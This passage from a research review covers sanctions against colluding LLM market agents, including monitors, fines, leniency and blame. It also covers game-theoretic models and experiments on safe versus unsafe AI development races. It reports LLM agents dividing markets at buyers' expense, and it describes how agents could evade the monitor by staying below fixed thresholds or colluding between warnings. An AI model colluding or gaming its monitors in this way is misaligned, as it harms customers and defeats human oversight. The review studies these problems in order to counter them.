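- **Written prohibition:** the prompt forbade collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and said that someone might be monitoring them.
- **Public rulebook:** a program monitored the market and applied penalties.

The monitoring program looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, a firm that dominates one good, and a firm that mostly makes one good. If these signals cross fixed thresholds, it opens a case. A second program then takes whichever step the rulebook allows and records it in a permanent log.

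| Status | What leads to it | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Evidence of collusion | No immediate cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | Evidence persists during the warning | 35% of the round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a $200 minimum | Clean rounds or a credit |
| Suspended | A long enough run of coordination | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

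After two clean rounds, firms earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. To qualify, they must keep market concentration, the sum of their squared market shares, at or below 0.65. With two firms, one can still hold about 77% of the market for a good, so the rules allow more concentration than competition would produce.

The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. A complete division of the market scores 4 (severe).

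| | No rules | Written prohibition | Public rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The rulebook reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents.

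The threat of sanctions was rarely enough on its own, as only nine of the 90 runs had no enforcement. Across all the runs, the rulebook led to 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

### Did the fines or the notices do the work?

Under the rulebook, every agent also received a notice each round with both firms' status, any penalties, and instructions for recovering, including the advice to "diversify across commodities". The collusion tier measures specialisation, so agents could improve the score used to judge them by following this advice. They might have followed it even without fines.

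The experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no condition with notices alone or fines alone. The researchers varied how prominently the notices mentioned fines and how credits worked, but they don't report the results. Lower profits can't separate the effects either, since both fines and the extra cost of making the more expensive good could reduce profits.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested warnings and penalties separately on two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents reached 0.57 with a prompt that discouraged unprofitable actions. A warning about monitoring lowered this to 0.24. Penalties that the agents knew about only through their lower profits lowered it to 0.08. This suggests that penalties can work without being announced, but with only seven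 runs per condition, the difference between the warning and the penalties could be due to chance.

Garra's penalties grew with the amount and duration of overcharging, following a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that rise with the overcharge change the price an established cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't.

An instruction alone can also break up collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. Surprisingly, the prohibition in the Cournot experiment failed with the same model. One possible reason is that it included an instruction for each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, and avoiding specialisation meant making more of a good that was expensive to produce. Even an effective instruction may have limited use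 as regulation, because firms have little reason to include it and authorities can't easily check whether they have.

The Cournot experiment was also limited to two firms that couldn't talk to each other, and its thresholds never changed, so agents that learned the thresholds could stay just below them. The researchers tried several versions of the rulebook before choosing one, but they don't describe a similar search for a better prohibition.

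### Penalties that agents can recover from

A fine of 100% of profits gives an agent no reason to stop colluding unless stopping ends the fine. Suppose the fine takes everything a colluding agent earns in the running game. If the fine is permanent, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. If the fine ends after two rounds without collusion, the agent can stop colluding, earn nothing for those two rounds, and then earn 1 point per round. At δ = 0.8, the discounted total is 3.2 points.

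Starting with a warning also limits the harm from false alarms, because an innocent firm is penalized only if the monitor flags it again, much like the earlier requirement of two pieces of evidence. But guilty firms keep their profits for longer, and an agent could collude until it receives a warning, behave until the warning expires, then resume colluding. A longer memory for repeat offences would make this less profitable, but would also make mistakes harder to undo.

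Graduated sanctions are one of the principles that Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that successfully managed shared resources. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies her principles to firms that employ both people and AI agents. There is less evidence on graduated sanctions for AI agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't compare their ladder of penalties with a single fixed fine, so we don't know whether its gradual steps improved the results.

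*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that agent societies need more than punishment. Agents must be able to understand a sanction, the body imposing it must be legitimate, and the penalty should be proportionate and reversible. The paper proposes testing models together with the institutions that govern them, including ways of repairing cooperation after a violation. It also warns against simply maximising cooperation, which would be the wrong aim in a market where sellers cooperate to fix prices.

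This fits the earlier experiments, in which language models that punished heavily often destroyed much of what their group could gain. But to find out which parts of an institution matter most, a designer would still need to remove the warnings, fines and routes to recovery one at a time and see what changes.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities often offer leniency to a cartel member that reports the others. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel mentioned in the first section.

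Suppose two agents each expect collusion to earn them 5 points more than competition, as in the running game at δ = 0.8. Without a confession, the authority has a 10% chance of catching them, in which case it fines each agent 20 points. An agent that trusts its partner to stay silent expects to gain 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 points by also staying silent, and nothing by confessing. Immunity alone therefore doesn't make confession the dominant choice.

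Confessing becomes attractive once the agents distrust each other. If its partner confesses, a silent agent loses 20 points. If both confess and a coin toss decides who was first, each loses an average of 10. An agent should therefore confess if it thinks there is more than about a 23% chance that its partner will. A reward of more than 3 points would make confessing the better choice whether or not the partner confesses.

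Idowu and colleagues also describe a leniency rule for pricing agents that Banerjee proposed in 2023. The platform promises extra revenue to the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate. In the running game, a guarantee of 1 extra point per round during retaliation would make undercutting worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 points, more than the 10 from colluding. If both sellers undercut immediately, nobody retaliates and the platform pays nothing. But the sellers could stage a price cut and retaliation to collect the money, earning 3 points per round between them instead of the 2 from competing.

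Leniency may work better with agents that can understand the offer than with simple learners. An agent that learned to collude by trial and error may not know that it is colluding, so it would have nothing to confess. Agents that do understand the offer may make false reports, and former partners may retaliate against an informer.

### Whom to blame, and for what

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that a program that colludes with one partner usually stops when it meets a different one, which makes it hard to blame collusion on a single program. The Cournot rulebook nevertheless penalises firms individually. In one of its printed notices, a firm is losing all its profits while its rival's status is listed as clear. The rival may have diversified first, but both firms must take part for a market to be divided between them.

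An authority could instead fine the companies that own the agents. Idowu and colleagues warn that this may be unfair if nobody programmed the agents to collude. But the owners keep the profits and can monitor prices or replace an agent, and fines give them a reason to do so.

Holding owners responsible also helps when an owner replaces a punished agent with an altered copy. With Q-learning programs, the replacement might itself disrupt the collusion, because the new program wouldn't be adapted to its partner's strategy. Language models seem to depend less on a shared history. Two new agents can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds, so replacing one may erase its record without ending the collusion.

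Collusion can also be hard to distinguish from behaviour that merely looks coordinated. Two firms might cut output together because their costs have risen, or because they run the same model. Keppo and colleagues found that two models of different sizes kept prices about as high as two identical ones, so using different models doesn't rule out collusion.

Some coordination is partly useful. In the Cournot market, complete specialisation raises the price from about $63 to $70 and cuts buyers' gains from trade by a third. But the combined gains of buyers and firms fall by only about 3%, because each good is made entirely by the firm that can produce it at lower cost. The best outcome would be for firms to specialise and still charge low prices, but the rulebook would penalise them for it.

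*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that people should keep authority over the goals and acceptable risks of such institutions. In this market, that would include deciding how to weigh buyers' losses against lower production costs. An authority could base its penalties on prices instead of specialisation, but it would need to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price in a simulated market, but a regulator in a real market has to estimate it and may not know the firms' costs.

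## What do sanctions and rewards do in a race between AI developers?

In a race between AI developers, the players are firms or research teams. A developer that skips safety work may win a valuable market, but people outside the race may suffer if its system fails. The danger to outsiders here comes from competition, whereas sellers that collude gain at their customers' expense by cooperating.

### A prize for finishing first

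Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model that several later studies extend. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and completes one step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and completes s steps (s > 1). The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that always acts unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

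Suppose the race is 100 steps long, the prize is 10,000 points and s is 1.5. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each earns an average of 50 points per round. Two unsafe developers finish after about 67 rounds and earn 75 points per round each if they avoid disaster. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one earns 150, and the safe one gets almost nothing. Allowing for disasters, and leaving out the small costs and revenues of each round, the average payoffs are:

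| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

Together, the developers do better by acting safely if 50 is more than (1 − risk) × 75. In general, this means

risk > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% here.

Whether safe behaviour spreads is a separate question. Han and colleagues assume that developers imitate those who earn more. In a large population where random changes are rare, safe behaviour is the likelier of the two to take over if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. Here, 50 + 0 must be more than (1 − risk) × (150 + 75), or in general

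risk > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78%. The two boundaries create three regions:

- **Above 78%**, safety is better for the developers and it spreads.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, safety is better for them, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- **Below 33%**, unsafe development is better for them and it spreads. They call this the innovation zone.

Developers that start safely and then copy their rival don't change these boundaries, because the unsafe rival is ahead by the time they respond. More competitors make the problem worse, since one unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. With five teams, the upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

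The dilemma zone contains two games, with the boundary at a risk of 67%. At 60%, a developer gains by acting unsafely whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, racing against a safe rival earns 45 points and staying safe earns 50, so the game is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, developers that trust each other to be safe have no reason to race, and a temporary incentive might be enough.

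The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and sometimes lose it, so their main advantage is getting it sooner. Finishing sooner is valuable if they can move on to another project. If only the total payoff mattered, they would do better by developing safely at almost any level of risk.

Han and colleagues also study races so long that the revenue from each round matters more than the prize. With their usual parameter values and no monitoring, safety is better for the developers only when the risk of disaster is above 50%, but developers that copy their rivals displace unsafe ones from 25%. For risks between 25% and 50%, they therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking. However, their payoffs omit the copiers' risk of disaster, even though copiers act unsafely after the first round against an unsafe rival. If copiers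 faced the same risk as unsafe developers, their threshold would also be 50%, and there would be no excess caution to correct.

### Slowing down unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added sanctions that reduce a developer's speed. A safe developer might report a rival for misconduct or refuse to share research with it. This slows the rival, but it also takes time and effort, so it slows the safe developer too.

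If both lose the same amount of speed, the unsafe developer still wins the prize, but later. In the example, a sanction of half a step per round lowers the upper boundary of the dilemma zone from 78% to about 72%, and a sanction of one step lowers it to 60%. A sanction of 1.5 steps stops both developers and removes the dilemma zone.

A sanction therefore has to be strong to have much effect, but a strong one can work even if it harms the punisher as much as the target. A punisher that halts the race also gives up its own remaining revenue, so rational developers might not believe a threat to do this, and safe developers would rather leave the punishing to others.

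A sanction that slows the rival much more than the punisher has the opposite problem. Suppose it slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the rival by one step. The punisher then moves 0.7 steps per round and the rival 0.5, so the punisher overtakes and wins after about 142 rounds. This gives safe developers an advantage even when the risk is only 20%. The population then shifts towards safety, and developers earn 50 points per round instead of 60. Han and colleagues call this *over-regulation*.

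### Speeding up safe developers

Safe developers can also help each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In the 2020 model, a rewarder gives up some of its own speed to make another safe developer faster. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone for rewarders becomes

1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s).

If helping sets a developer back 1.5 steps and moves the other forward 3, the boundary falls from 78% to 44%. Two developers who help each other this way each advance 2.5 steps per round, faster than unsafe developers and without the risk.

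As with other peer rewards, developers that accept rewards but give none soon replace those that give them. Rewarders can start a shift away from unsafe development, but in the dilemma zone, unsafe developers then displace the safe ones and the cycle begins again. In most of this zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more.

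The same free riding explains why rewards don't cause over-regulation at low risk. Safe developers that don't give rewards replace those that do, and are then replaced by unsafe developers. An institution that kept paying for safety wouldn't be replaced this way, so its subsidies could also discourage risk-taking that benefits the developers.

Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

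### Punishing only broken promises

An authority that can't measure the risk could let developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before they race, two developers can agree to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an institution slows it down. If either refuses to sign, nobody faces a sanction, and developers that were willing to commit usually act unsafely too.

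At a risk of 20%, two developers earn 50 points each if they sign and keep their promise but 60 if they refuse and race, so they do better by refusing. At 60%, keeping the promise still earns 50 but refusing earns 30, so they do better by signing. Ignoring the points lost in making the agreement, signing is worthwhile above a risk of 33%, the same level above which safety is better for both developers.

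Sanctions are then needed only for a developer that signs and races anyway, since it could earn 60 points against an honest partner at that level of risk. In the simulations, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate at low risk, those that commit and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those that are always safe dominate at high risk. Some cheats survive if punishment is inefficient. The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats instead.

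*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares punishing all unsafe behaviour with punishing only broken commitments. Punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it in the dilemma zone, but also in the innovation zone, where the reduction is unwanted. Punishing only broken commitments avoids this unwanted reduction.

Refusing to sign hurts a developer more under this scheme than in Ogbo and colleagues' simulations, because the developer then usually faces an unsafe rival. The threat of an unsafe rival is also a weakness, because one refusal leads to two unsafe developers. If the same rule applied to a group of five, a single refusal could release the other four from their commitments.

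### When outsiders bear the loss

In these models, a disaster mainly harms the developer that caused it. The 2019 paper also includes a version in which the disaster destroys a safe rival's earnings, and the boundaries for short races don't change. But the safe rival has already lost the race, so it has almost no earnings to lose. Neither version counts harm to anyone other than the developers.

Suppose each developer's disaster costs outsiders k times that developer's share of the prize. Counting this loss, unsafe development is better overall only if

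risk < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

With s = 1.5, the limits are:

| Outsiders' loss, as a multiple of a developer's share of the prize | Highest risk at which racing is better overall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

The developers' own incentives don't change, so unsafe development still spreads at any risk below 78%. Much of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

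Counting harm to outsiders can reverse the conclusion about over-regulation. At a risk of 20%, the strong sanction reduced each developer's payoff by 10 points per round. If outsiders lose ten times a developer's share in a disaster, preventing unsafe development saves them 150 points per developer per round. Outsiders may also benefit from getting the technology sooner. If they gain as much as the developers do, their losses have to be twice as large to produce the same limits.

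Voluntary commitments work less well in this case. At a risk of 20%, both developers refuse to sign, so they race without facing any sanction, even if the expected harm to outsiders is enormous. To prevent this, an authority would have to make the commitment compulsory, penalise refusal or pay developers enough to sign.

How developers learn about the risk also matters. Imitators can learn it by watching others fail, so the commitment scheme works without anyone estimating the risk. But they would learn too late from a catastrophe that happens only once. Even if developers ignore outsiders, uncertainty about the risk can make acting safely the better choice. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, for example, racing earns an average of 45 points, compared with 50 from acting safely.

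As the first section noted, models of large populations also fit a handful of firms poorly, and the race may not have a single winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting their social context. Its examples of more cooperative arrangements include shared safety tests and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely.

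### Can a shared catastrophe restrain developers?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers can still have a reason to race even when a disaster would harm all of them. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every developer would lose 1,000 points. A developer that waits still expects to lose 100 points. If deploying first carries the same risk, the developer expects to lose 100 points either way, so only the prize for winning the race affects its choice.

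Tan finds that developers would no longer deploy too early if they faced a private liability of twice the shared loss, or if the winner had to share enough of the prize. However, a firm can't pay more than it owns. Tan accepts that enforcement could also be impossible after an existential disaster, since courts might not survive, but argues that liability would still deter developers beforehand because they can't tell whether a failure would be small enough to survive.

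The losses cancel out only if waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose restraint can reduce the risk. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that ends their profits.

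Firms that start level with safety research do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth,

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed. Profit growth is the rate at which each firm's profits rise when both race, and the effective hazard summarises the disaster risk from racing. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the hazard has to be at least 5% a year.

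This doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. At intermediate levels, both can be equilibria, so firms may need help to coordinate. When the hazard is high, restraint is an equilibrium and perpetual racing isn't, even without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh assume firms care only about profits. Firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

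Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a system can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency about internal systems could support restraint without any fine. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for restraint in September 2026, asking developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported him.

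Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

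Extra resources can improve safety when a race has few competitors, because firms spend some of them on safety work, but they increase the risk when there are many. Penalties that take resources from developers could therefore reduce safety when there are few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that binding commitments, a cautious public developer and limits on the number of firms can each help in some circumstances.

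### Regulators and users as players

Regulators may also need incentives to regulate effectively. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) puts language models in the roles of developers, regulators and users. Incentives for regulators promoted effective regulation when users trusted AI systems unconditionally, but results could get worse when users made their trust conditional. The language models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted, and results varied from one language model to another.

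This seems to conflict with an earlier theoretical finding, cited in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), that safe development requires users to base their trust on how effective regulators are. The two results may be compatible if conditional trust helps only when users have good information about regulators. The 2025 paper adds commentators who can investigate developers and monitor regulators, although these commentators also need an incentive to do careful work.

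Regulation that is too weak could also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety standards for a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist. A low standard might backfire if, for example, the general-purpose developer cut its own safety work and left the specialist to meet the requirement.

### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a short version of the race. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end won 100 points. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the experiment.

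At 60%, two players who always acted unsafely would expect about 27 points each, compared with 59 if both were always safe. People still often chose unsafe development, about as often at 90% as at 60%. They were more likely to act unsafely after their rival had, and those behind generally took more risks than those ahead.

Sanctioning one unsafe developer might therefore also discourage its rivals from copying it. But a sanction that leaves a developer far behind could make it more reckless. Both ideas need testing, because the experiment included no sanctions and the researchers did not plan their analyses of rivals' behaviour and race position in advance.

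Language models are a doubtful substitute for human players in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play it. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Each model usually kept to a narrow range of strategies, while people used many.

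Position in the race didn't have a consistent effect, either. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt gave it a persona that liked taking risks, it acted unsafely more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a simulated developer that ignores a sanction may have failed to track the state of the race.
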